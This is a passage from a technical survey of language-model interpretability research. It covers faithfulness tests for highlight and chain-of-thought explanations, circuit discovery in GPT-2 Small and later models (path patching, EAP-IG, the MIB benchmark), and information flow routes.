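The framework also measures complexity, simulatability and agreement with human annotations. Complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few parts of the input receive nearly all the weight. Four equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Simulatability is a proxy for how useful the explanations are to a person. To measure it, the researchers trained a second model to predict the original model's answers and checked how much it improved when its input included the explanations.

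The researchers tested Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, applying each to single words, word pairs and phrase pairs. The models were BERT and BART, fine-tuned on SNLI (the dataset behind e-SNLI) and the fact-checking dataset FEVER. Single-word explanations scored best on comprehensiveness, and phrase-pair explanations scored best on sufficiency. Phrase-pair explanations also helped the second model most and came closest to the pairs people marked.

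Phrases that people find sensible can be enough to preserve a model's prediction, yet removing them changes the prediction less often than removing single words does. This can happen when the input contains several sufficient reasons for the prediction and the explanation covers only one. It may also result from how the researchers built the phrases. They grouped related words with a clustering algorithm and scored each pair of phrases by averaging the scores of its word pairs, so a phrase may include words that hardly affect the prediction.

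A similar tension appeared in CLUE, a system from 2026 that writes explanations of a model's uncertainty about a claim. Sun reports that one version, which steers the model's attention towards the extracted phrase pairs, scored higher for faithfulness on an extended form of the insertion test. People found the other version, which puts the pairs in the prompt, more helpful. She suggests that fragments of text can leave out context that people need.

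### Highlights with a known source

Removing words to test an explanation produces unnatural inputs, and there is usually no correct explanation to compare with. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, therefore built cases in which the answer shows whether the model used its memory or a supplied passage. For example, they asked where the Welsh football club Newport County is headquartered and supplied a passage that falsely placed it in Ankara. If the model answers *Newport*, it has relied on memory, but if it answers *Ankara*, it has used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight *Ankara* in the passage.

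The framework has four scenarios, each designed to resemble a problem that arises when a system retrieves documents for a model:

| Scenario | Passages supplied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | One that contradicts the model's memory | The club is in Ankara |
| Irrelevant | One about something else | A wrestling company is in Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | Two that contradict the model's memory | The club is in Ankara; the club is in Calgary |
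| Mixed | One irrelevant and one conflicting | The wrestling company is in Santiago; the club is in Ankara |

For a single passage, the main measure compares cases where the model used the passage with cases where it used its memory:

$$\text{margin} = \text{rank}_{\text{memory}} - \text{rank}_{\text{passage}}$$

Each term in the margin is the average rank of the passage's words among the top highlights, with 1 for the most important word. If these words average rank 12 when the model relied on memory and rank 5 when it used the passage, the margin is 7. A positive margin means the highlights rank the passage's words as more important when the model used the passage, as they should. With two passages, the researchers can compare the ranks within one example. They also test whether the top scores predict which source the model used, partly with description-length probes, and whether the answer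 word in the passage ranks first.

Sun and colleagues applied the framework to five language models and four datasets. They tested feature ablation, which masks each token in turn, integrated gradients, attention weights and their own method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head that matters most for using the supplied context and turns its attention into highlights. It performed best overall, while integrated gradients and attention weights did poorly in most scenarios. Gradient techniques had done well in the 2020 study, but that study used different models, tasks and criteria. The new results therefore don't contradict its ranking, but they show that the ranking doesn't carry over to this use.

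All four methods became less accurate as the passages grew longer. With two passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later one, while attention weights and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Highlights that fall mainly in one passage may therefore reflect its position. Sun also notes in her thesis that MechLight relies on a single head, which may miss much of what determines the answer.

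The ground truth is also limited because it identifies the source of the answer but not every influence on it. A model that answers *Newport* may have processed the passage about Ankara and rejected it, so highlighting the passage would not be entirely wrong. The framework also needs passages that contradict what the model learned in training. In ordinary use, the two often agree, so the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

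### Training for faithfulness

Chain-of-thought reasoning has no comparable ground truth. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead reasoned that if two tests measure the same quality, training a model to do better on one should also improve its score on the other.

They compared contextual measures, which alter the text or analyse how it contributes to the output, with a parametric measure, which alters the model's weights. The contextual ones were CC-SHAP and the four tests from Lanham and colleagues. For those four, the researchers used the change in the probability of the original answer instead of a simple pass or fail. The parametric measure builds on Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method:

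$$\text{ff}_{\text{cont}} = \frac{\text{number of steps whose unlearning changes the answer}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

If the reasoning has five steps and unlearning any one of two of them changes the answer, the score is 0.4.

The FaithMATE framework first samples several chains of reasoning for each question and scores them with one measure of faithfulness. It then trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one (direct preference optimisation). Finally, it scores the trained model's reasoning with all six measures. CC-SHAP required too much computation to train on, so it was used only for evaluation. The models were Gemma 3-4B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and the questions came from OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and LogiQA, which tests logic.

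Training on a contextual measure raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases, but by very different amounts. On OpenBookQA, training on filler tokens raised it by 0.040, about 83% of the gain from training directly on the parametric measure. Training on added mistakes raised it by only 0.010. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens produced 79% of the direct gain, and training on early answering produced 23%.

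In the other direction, training on the parametric measure improved contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, where the count excludes Llama with supervised fine-tuning. Scores for early answering and filler tokens improved in every case, on average by more than 80% of the gain from training on those measures directly. Sun and colleagues conclude that the parametric measure is the more reliable target for training. However, the counts alone hardly show an asymmetry, since scores improved in 47 of 55 cases (85%) in this direction and 40 of 48 (83%) in the other. The better evidence is that the size of the parametric gain depended so much on which contextual measure was used for training. The gains are also small in absolute terms. An increase of 0.040 means that unlearning changes the answer for four more steps in every hundred.

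The contextual measures agreed less well with one another. Training on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If gains and losses were equally likely, about half would improve. Scores on the adding-mistakes and paraphrasing tests didn't consistently improve together, which is understandable because a model does well on the first by changing its answer when the reasoning changes, and on the second by keeping its answer when the reasoning is reworded. Both measures may be reasonable, but a higher score on one isn't enough to call a model's reasoning more faithful.

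Merging the weights of models trained on different measures only partly reduced this problem. When the researchers read the new reasoning, they found that contextual training usually brought the reasoning and the answer closer together. Parametric training changed the text less, sometimes making it refer more explicitly to relevant facts.

FaithMATE can show how the measures relate, but not which is right. Sun describes this as its basic limitation, since nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and there may be no single text that expresses it. The measures also start from the model's written reasoning, so they can miss a computation that affects the answer but never appears in the text. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found in 2026 that making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the score substantially. Part of the parametric effect may therefore come from general damage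 to the model.

### Explanations and circuits

The deletion tests for highlights closely resemble the tests for a circuit. Sufficiency and circuit faithfulness are both measured by keeping only the chosen parts and checking the output. Comprehensiveness is measured by removing the highlighted text, which corresponds to disabling the circuit and checking that the behaviour breaks down.

Because a circuit is part of the model, researchers can test it by running it, and it can pass a faithfulness test even if nobody understands it, like the largely uninterpreted circuits in CodeLlama. A written explanation can't be run, so researchers have to work out what else should be true if its claim about the computation is correct, then test that. This is why the Copenhagen tests are indirect and numerous.

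An explanation can also be faithful without describing a mechanism. If a model predicts *are* because the subject is *keys*, then highlighting *keys* is correct whether one attention head or ten transmitted the information that the subject is plural. A circuit would show which heads were involved, but a list of them would mean little to a fact-checker. MechLight converts one head's activity into highlighted words that a person can read, but its bias towards the earlier passage shows that the highlights need to be tested separately.

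## Circuit analysis in Amsterdam

In 2023, Michael Hanna of the University of Amsterdam helped work out how GPT-2 Small picks a plausible end date for a war. He did this work in a programme run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, and received comments from the language-processing groups in Amsterdam and at the Technion in Israel. At the time, many computational linguists did not know that another community was studying the same models.

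### How the two communities met

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, circuits researchers mostly shared their findings through blogs, forums such as LessWrong, chat groups and invitation-only workshops until mid-2023. Some people in the AI safety community opposed publication altogether because they feared it would advance dangerous capabilities. The circuits researchers may have taken the linguists' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

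When the circuits work began to reach academic conferences, linguists complained on social media that they had seen much of it before. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion wrote that one paper ignored about five years of research on its subject. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The complaints had some basis. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading circuits researcher, credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. But the circuits researchers also explained how pairs of attention heads work together, while earlier work on transformers had mostly described heads one at a time.

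In December 2023, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited circuits researchers to a panel about the divide. Nanda conceded that his community had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences but still neglected the specialist workshops and tracks for interpretability. Jaap Jumelet and Hosein Mohebbi, who co-edited that year's workshop proceedings, taught the tutorial in Malta three months later with Hanna, Alishahi and Zuidema. The tutorial's reading list, on the InDeep website, included both the Amsterdam work on attention flow and Anthropic's articles. It also listed EAP-IG, a new method for finding circuits, as "coming soon".

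### The greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences such as *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*. GPT-2 splits a year like 1732 into two tokens, 17 and 32, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They varied the noun, the century and the start year, and measured how much more probability the model gave to possible end years than to impossible ones. For a start year of 1732, the score is

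$$\sum_{y > 32} p_y \; - \sum_{y \le 32} p_y$$

The average across 10,000 sentences was 81.7%, on a scale from −100% to 100%. The probabilities rose sharply just after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, probably because GPT-2 had learned roughly how long wars and dynasties last.

The researchers used path patching to find the components responsible. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output for every later component that receives it, while path patching replaces it along only one chosen route. For example, the feed-forward block in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small affects the prediction both directly and through layer 11, the last of the model's 12 layers (numbered from 0). To test the direct route, the researchers computed what the block would have produced if the war had started in 1701. They used this output in the final prediction but let layer 11 receive the original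 one. If the block normally favours years after the start year, it will now favour years from 02 onwards, including impossible ones such as 15, and the score will fall.

They worked backwards from the prediction, first testing the direct route to it from each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. The last four blocks and one head in layer 9 mattered most. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so these blocks can use the start year at the end of the sentence only if attention heads have copied it there. They then patched the routes that lead through these blocks, which brought the circuit to seven heads, in layers 5 to 9.

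The researchers then tested the whole circuit by feeding the 1701 version of each sentence to every part of the model outside it. The score was still 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's (89.5% in the paper). When they corrupted only the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model gave more probability to impossible years than to possible ones.

The logit lens suggested what each part does. Applied to the heads' outputs, it ranked the start year above every other token, which fits the idea that they copy it. Blocks 9 and 10 raised the scores of the years after the start year, and block 11 mainly raised those of the first 50 or so. Block 8 showed no such pattern. The table, which gives the fall in performance when the researchers patched each block's direct or indirect routes, shows why:

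| Feed-forward block | Direct route (%) | Through later blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 39 |
| 9 | 28 | 32 |
| 10 | 56 | 16 |

Block 8 therefore works mainly by preparing information for the later blocks. Block 11 has only a direct route because it comes last.

Most of the 3,072 neurons in block 10 could be patched with almost no effect. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because the cutoff has to move with the start year. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores for the possible end years, and the start year can change only the strength of that pattern. The ten most important neurons, added together, roughly produced the right cutoff.

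The circuit also worked on some related tasks. When everything else was corrupted, it recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences that give the start of an event and then a later year, and 88.9% on sentences about the price range of a luxury item. It recovered only 67.8% on rising sequences of years, but adding one more feed-forward block and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

GPT-2 also used the circuit where it gave the wrong answer. After *The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17*, the right answer is a number below 32, but GPT-2 used the same circuit and predicted a higher one. For *1732 is smaller than 17*, the circuit would have given a right answer, but GPT-2 used other components and repeated 32. The first error comes from applying a working mechanism in the wrong place, which a list of correct and incorrect answers would not have shown.

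### Finding circuits with gradients

Tracing routes by hand takes a lot of work, and testing every connection separately takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and patching each one requires a separate run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which grew out of a proposal by Nanda in 2023, estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect is

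$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean sentence and $z'_u$ is its output on a corrupted one, such as *The key on the cabinet* instead of *The keys on the cabinet*. $L$ is the loss, which rises as the model does worse on the task, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean sentence. The score is the change in the input multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to it.

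Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) pointed out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this fast method for finding circuits is almost the same calculation as input × gradient, an older technique for highlighting important words. Olah had distinguished circuits from saliency maps, but this method is closely related to them. It also has the same weakness, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

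Suppose that performance on a task is min(z, 1), so it rises with an activation z until z reaches 1 and then stays level. The loss is −min(z, 1). If the clean value of z is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, patching reduces performance from 1 to 0, a cost of 1. But at z = 2 the curve is flat and the gradient is 0, so EAP gives

$$(0 - 2) \times 0 = 0$$

The edge looks useless, although removing it destroys performance. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, solves this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from the corrupted value to the clean one. Between 0 and 1 the gradient of the loss is −1, and between 1 and 2 it is 0, so the average is −½ and the estimate is

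$$(0 - 2) \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1$$

This is the true cost. The combined method, EAP-IG, approximates the average in $m$ steps:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the word vectors of the clean and corrupted sentences. The path therefore runs through blends of the two inputs, and the model processes each blend. Hanna and colleagues used five steps. In the example, the gradient is −1 at the first two of these and 0 at the other three, so the estimate would be 0.8 instead of 1, at about five times the cost of EAP.

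### Overlap and faithfulness

Earlier researchers had judged EAP mainly by whether it found the components people had found by hand, and it did well on that test. Hanna and colleagues instead measured circuit faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on the corrupted input. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85.

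On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input and the researchers removed them. At 100 and 200 edges, this removed the whole circuit. The other methods avoided the problem by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first feed-forward block, which is essential for a faithful circuit.

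EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task when both used the task's own measure of performance. But on the task about Mary and John, circuits from both methods reached only about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates weren't consistently closer than EAP's to the true patching effects. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few dozen most important edges better.

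The researchers also compared circuits across nine tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either, and tested each circuit's faithfulness on the other circuits' tasks. Across all pairs, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of this came from easy cases, in which circuits with little in common failed on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeeded.

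Moderate overlap was much less informative. Overlap was 0.58 between the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category, such as *gems* after *diamonds, and other*. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is a single number for each pair of circuits, so it cannot capture this difference. If a circuit of ten components lies inside one of twenty, the overlap is 0.5, and the larger circuit may be able to do the smaller one's task but not the reverse. Overlap also counts every shared part equally, even though losing one essential edge can disable a circuit.

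*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether language models use separate mechanisms for two kinds of skill. Formal skills concern the rules of a language, such as agreement, while functional skills involve using language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The question has a parallel in neuroscience, where brain scans have identified a network that responds selectively to language. In a language model, low overlap between the circuits for formal and functional skills would not establish that the mechanisms are separate, because the few shared components might be the essential ones. Researchers would also have to run the circuits on each other's tasks.

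### A common benchmark

By 2025 there were many ways to find circuits, and each new paper tended to choose its own tests. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Hanna also worked on, compares them on four tasks: the Mary and John task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1-8B.

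The benchmark tests each method at several circuit sizes, because the best method for tiny circuits may not be the best for large ones. Let $k$ be the proportion of the model's edges in a circuit and $f(k)$ the faithfulness of the circuit of that size. The two main scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model. If a circuit omits the components that work against the right answer, its faithfulness may be 1.5. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be an excellent 1.5 and CMD a poor 0.5. CPR therefore suits researchers who want to find the parts that support a behaviour, while CMD suits those who want to find everything that affects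 it.

EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. Patching every edge individually did not always score best, although it measures exactly what EAP and EAP-IG estimate. On the Mary and John task, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen 2.5, where random circuits scored 0.72. The method was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the poor Qwen result. It also tests each edge while all the others are intact, and removing many edges together can have a different effect.

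The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop turned the benchmark into a competition, with Mohebbi and Sarti among the organisers. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The table compares two of the entries with the existing methods. Each cell gives CMD (lower is better), then CPR (higher is better).

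| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen 2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Stable edges | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of three versions of EAP with those of Edge Pruning, the Princeton method that puts learned gates on edges. The gates start from EAP-IG's scores. A team that included Belinkov submitted the stable-edges entry. The same edge could help on some examples of a task and hurt on others, so the team resampled the data many times and discarded edges whose effect kept changing sign. They also fixed the proportion of helpful edges in the circuit and replaced the usual greedy search with an exact optimisation.

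The organisers declared no clear winner because the ensemble had the strongest CPR scores and the stable-edges method had especially strong CMD scores. There was little room for improvement in CMD on the Mary and John task, where EAP-IG already scored close to zero. There was more room on the harder tasks. On the more difficult science questions, the best score for Llama was 0.18, from plain EAP, and no team submitted circuits for those questions. The stable-edges method did badly on Llama's multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09 for EAP.

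A second track tests whether researchers can locate a particular step of a computation inside a hidden state. Adding 17 and 25, for example, requires carrying a 1 from the ones column. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, replacing it with the value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The strongest existing method overall, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the hidden state to swap. For Llama, it produced the expected answer to such additions 65% of the time in the best layer.

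The only team that entered this track added nonlinear functions to the method. This raised Llama's average across layers from 75% to 84% on a task about facts such as which continent a city is in, but it didn't help with carrying. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function might find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have, and compare this to probes that memorise their labels. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 objection to probes therefore also applies to this method, even though it intervenes on the model.

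### Whether a faithful circuit is the right one

Many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, so a high faithfulness score can't show that a method has found the one the model uses. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argue that a circuit should also be complete, meaning that it includes every important component, even those that lower performance. They expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. But completeness is hard to test. One approach is to disable random components in both the circuit and the full model and check whether the two still behave alike. This takes many runs, and there is no obvious way to choose which components to disable.

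The benchmark offers a partial check because it includes a model trained to solve the Mary and John task with a specified circuit. It measures how well each method's scores separate the edges inside that circuit from those outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is expected from guessing. The main version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73. Another version of EAP-IG did best, at 0.81, and exact patching scored only 0.28. The methods therefore rank differently at finding a known circuit than they do on faithfulness, although a model trained to contain one may differ from an ordinary language model.

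A faithful circuit may also remain unexplained, as the CodeLlama circuits largely did. Even in the greater-than circuit, whose parts have identifiable roles, it is unclear how the feed-forward blocks compare two years. When Hanna, Liu and Variengien plotted the states entering these blocks, the start years appeared in numerical order, which suggested that the model might use their position on a number line. But removing the plotted dimensions hardly affected performance. Erasing everything a linear probe could read about the start year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

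The blocks might instead work as a lookup table that stores which years follow each start year. The researchers couldn't rule this out, and the model's failure on "smaller than" is evidence against a general ability to handle numbers. They place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic. Their circuit identifies the components to examine next and explains the mistake about wars that end before they start, though it doesn't fully explain how the model compares years.

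## Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, extracted circuits without patching or a corrupted sentence. Finding the greater-than circuit had taken many patching runs, and even EAP-IG needs a corrupted sentence to compare with the original. Javier Ferrando belonged to the Barcelona group that had developed ALTI and did this work during an internship at Meta, where Elena Voita was then a researcher. They traced a single prediction back through the model using ALTI's proximity score, which measures how much each vector contributes to the sum it is part of.

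### From the prediction down

Their graph has two nodes per token in every layer, one for the token's state after the attention block and one for its state after the feed-forward block. The edges are the vectors that add up to each state. After the attention block, the state at position $i$ is

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j)$$

where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on position $j$ and $f^h(x_j)$ is the vector it would copy from there at full weight. So there is one edge for the residual path and one for every combination of head and position. The state after the feed-forward block has only two incoming edges, the block's output and the residual path. The proximity score gives each edge its share of the state it feeds into.

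The search starts at the final state of the last token, which produces the prediction. It scores the incoming edges, drops those below a threshold, moves to the nodes at the other end of the remaining edges and repeats this until it reaches the input words. Suppose a two-layer model reads *The keys to the cabinet* and predicts *are*. Six of its edges might have these scores:

| State | Incoming edge | Importance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.05 |
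|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cabinet*, end of layer 2 | residual path | 0.70 | kept | kept |
| *cabinet*, end of layer 2 | feed-forward block | 0.30 | kept | kept |
| *cabinet*, after layer 2 attention | residual path | 0.80 | kept | kept |
| *cabinet*, after layer 2 attention | head A, from *keys* | 0.14 | kept | kept |
| *cabinet*, after layer 2 attention | head B, from *to* | 0.06 | dropped | kept |
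| *to*, after layer 1 attention | head C, from *keys* | 0.30 | not reached | kept |

With a threshold of 0.1, the graph contains one route from the subject to the prediction, through head A. With 0.05, it also contains a second, indirect route, in which head C copies information from *keys* to the word *to* and head B passes it on to *cabinet*. A threshold of 0.2 would remove head A and leave no link to the subject.

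Head C supplies only about 0.70 × 0.06 × 0.30, or 1.3%, of the final state. It stays in the graph because the threshold applies to its share of the state at *to*, not to its share of the prediction. ALTI multiplies the shares across layers, but Ferrando and Voita don't, which avoids rollout's assumption that each layer passes on a mixture in fixed proportions. But once the search reaches a minor node, it treats that node like any other, so the graph can include many components that hardly affect the prediction.

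The method is fast because it needs only one ordinary run of the model. It took 5 seconds for 50 examples of the task about Mary and John, while ACDC's developers reported 8 minutes.

### Comparison with patched circuits

Ferrando and Voita tested the method on the two GPT-2 Small circuits that other researchers had found by patching. They counted how often each attention head appeared in the routes at a threshold of 0.03. On the Mary and John task, the routes consisted largely of heads from the known circuit, but they also included several heads outside it that appeared in almost every example.

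These extra heads disappeared when the researchers subtracted the frequencies for sentences that name three different people once each. The extra heads therefore seem to perform general functions used in both kinds of sentence. Heads that attend to the previous token were also important for both kinds, although the patched circuit includes them. Unlike patching, which finds what differs between two inputs, the routes show everything that contributes to processing one of them.

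For the greater-than task, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had used contrast sentences with a start year of 01. Ferrando and Voita found the greater-than heads as active in those sentences as in the ordinary ones. They saw this as contradicting the original analysis, and explained that the model still has to rule out 00. When they changed the start year to 00, the same heads became less important. They concluded that patching is fragile because its results depend on a contrast sentence that a person has to choose.

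Patching does depend on that choice, but the result for 01 doesn't contradict the original circuit. Patching measures how much the prediction changes when the later blocks receive 01 instead of 32. A head can be equally active in both sentences and still carry the information that distinguishes them. The explanation for 00 also seems incomplete. Under the original scoring, an end year of 00 is also wrong when the start year is 00, so it isn't clear why the heads should matter so much less.

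### Heads that matter on ordinary text

Because their method does not need matched sentences, Ferrando and Voita could study Llama 2-7B on 1,000 ordinary sentences from the web. For each token, they recorded the importance of every head and feed-forward block, then plotted each token's list of numbers as a point on a plane, with similar lists close together.

Function words, such as prepositions and determiners, formed separate clusters by part of speech. Content words were mostly mixed together, though verbs were somewhat separate from nouns. The patterns depended more on the current token's part of speech than on the next one's. They also differed sharply between the first piece of a word and later pieces, and numbers formed two clusters for the same reason, one for first digits and one for later digits. These observations come from inspecting a plot, so they suggest patterns but don't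 measure their strength.

The difference between first and later pieces of a word led the researchers to look for heads that join the pieces. When the current token is a later piece, a subword-merging head takes more than half of its input from earlier pieces of the same word in at least 70% of cases, but it does almost nothing when the token is the first piece. These heads were among the most important in the lower layers.

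A previous-token head takes more than half of its input from the token before, again in at least 70% of cases. Several layers had such heads, and almost all of these were by far the most important in their layer. Voita and colleagues found the same type of head in translation encoders in 2019, but identified it by attention weights. The new definition uses what each head copies, which avoids overrating tokens that have large weights but very short vectors.

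In one small cluster in the plot, 823 of the 826 points were the first full stop in a text. At these positions, the attention and feed-forward blocks added almost nothing in most layers, and later tokens attended to the full stop much as they attend to the special token that begins every text. This happened even with the full stop in *St. Thomas*, which doesn't end a sentence. The researchers suggest checking whether this behaviour causes errors in generated text, but did not test this.

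They then compared 1,000 sentences from each of several other sources, including computer code, arithmetic and translated text in Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were active for only one. Code and non-English text had their own specialised heads, different from those for addition. The heads for non-English text were general, with none specific to a single foreign language.

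To see which words the specialised heads promote, Ferrando and Voita split each head's output matrix into its main directions and applied the unembedding to them. One head active on code raised the scores of *iOS*, *Xcode* and *iPhone* along one direction and of words related to Java along another. Heads for non-English text promoted words from several languages but not English. This is useful confirmation because it comes from the weights alone, whereas the importance scores come from running the model on particular texts.

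### What attribution misses

Ferrando and Voita also defended attribution by arguing that patching can mislead when later components compensate for a replaced one. Their method avoids this problem because it makes no changes to the model's computation, but it therefore can't show whether the prediction would change if a head were missing. They did not run the extracted routes alone to measure circuit faithfulness.

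Like ALTI's scores, the routes explain the model's final state as a whole, so they can't show why it predicted *are* instead of *is*. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it can show that a head copied information from *keys*, but not which earlier components made the head attend to that word.

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses both information flow routes and path patching to compare how models process English and Chinese, and reports that the routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components than path patching does. In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, the frequencies with which heads appeared in the routes for the Mary and John task had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages. The correlation between the English version of that task and an English task on verb tense was 0.48, so the 0.72 is weaker evidence of a shared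 mechanism than it would seem on its own.

The researchers also needed a method without contrast sentences for the tense task, in which the model had to complete sentences such as *Now I walk. Yesterday I also* with the past-tense form. Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, so there is no matched pair of Chinese sentences for patching to compare. In Qwen2-0.5B, the researchers used the routes to find one head that copies the verb in both languages and another, frequently active only in English, that promotes past-tense forms.

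### Routes during training

The method takes little computation, so it is practical to trace many versions of a large model. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) at LMU Munich traced the routes for 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, in 40 saved copies of OLMo-7B from the first part of its training and in the finished model. They sorted heads by how widely each contributed. General heads appeared in the routes for all kinds of tokens, while answer-specific heads appeared only for the answer to a particular fact.

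| Attention heads, out of 1,024 | First copy | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to a type of fact | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one answer | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The general heads remained fairly stable, while the answer-specific heads changed the most. The overlap between the answer-specific heads in the finished model and those in the copy before it was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. But that copy was trained on 838 billion tokens and the finished model on 2,731 billion, so the comparison spans more than two thirds of training. A head can also count as answer-specific because of a single fact, which makes this group likely to fluctuate.

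The feed-forward blocks looked much more stable. All 32 contributed throughout, mostly in a general role. Hakimi and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect their method, since a whole block contains thousands of neurons and is likely to contribute something for almost any token. They also used a much higher threshold for blocks (0.9) than for heads (0.1).

They did not check the routes against patching, which would have taken too much computation for 40 copies of a model this size. They also could not repeat the study on Pythia, the usual choice for research on training, because its attention and feed-forward blocks work in parallel and the method requires one to follow the other.

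### One notation for two traditions

Ferrando was also the first author of the 2024 primer on transformer language models, which sorts methods by two aims. Localisation finds the input words or components responsible for a prediction, and includes attribution, patching and circuits. Decoding finds what information a hidden state contains, and includes probes, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The same study may need both. For example, Hanna, Liu and Variengien located the greater-than heads by patching, then used the logit lens to see what those heads copied.

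Ferrando and colleagues describe all these methods in a single notation, which makes it easier to see where they overlap. They write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines the matrices that extract a vector from position $j$ and write it to the residual stream. In 2021, the Tohoku group used this form to measure context mixing, and researchers at Anthropic used it to describe circuits. Several methods differ only in what they do with $v_{ij}$:

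| Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Length of $v_{ij}$ | The Tohoku group's measure of contribution |
| Closeness of $v_{ij}$ to the block's whole output | ALTI's share, and the importance of an edge in a route |
| $v_{ij}$ multiplied by the unembedding | The direct effect on each word's logit |

The notation also connects attention rollout with circuits. If a model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward blocks, its output is the sum of four paths. A word's vector can go straight to the unembedding, through the first head, through the second, or through both. Abnar and Zuidema added up the same kinds of path in 2020, but used only the attention weights. With $W_{OV}$ included, each path yields a vector that the unembedding can convert into word scores.

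The primer's opening example is an agreement sentence with an attractor, *A report about the Impressionists has*. Contrastive attribution explains why the model predicts *has* instead of *have* by explaining the difference between the two logits. This narrows the explanation to grammatical number without a second sentence, so the method can partly replace contrast prompts, though the researcher must still choose the incorrect word to compare against.

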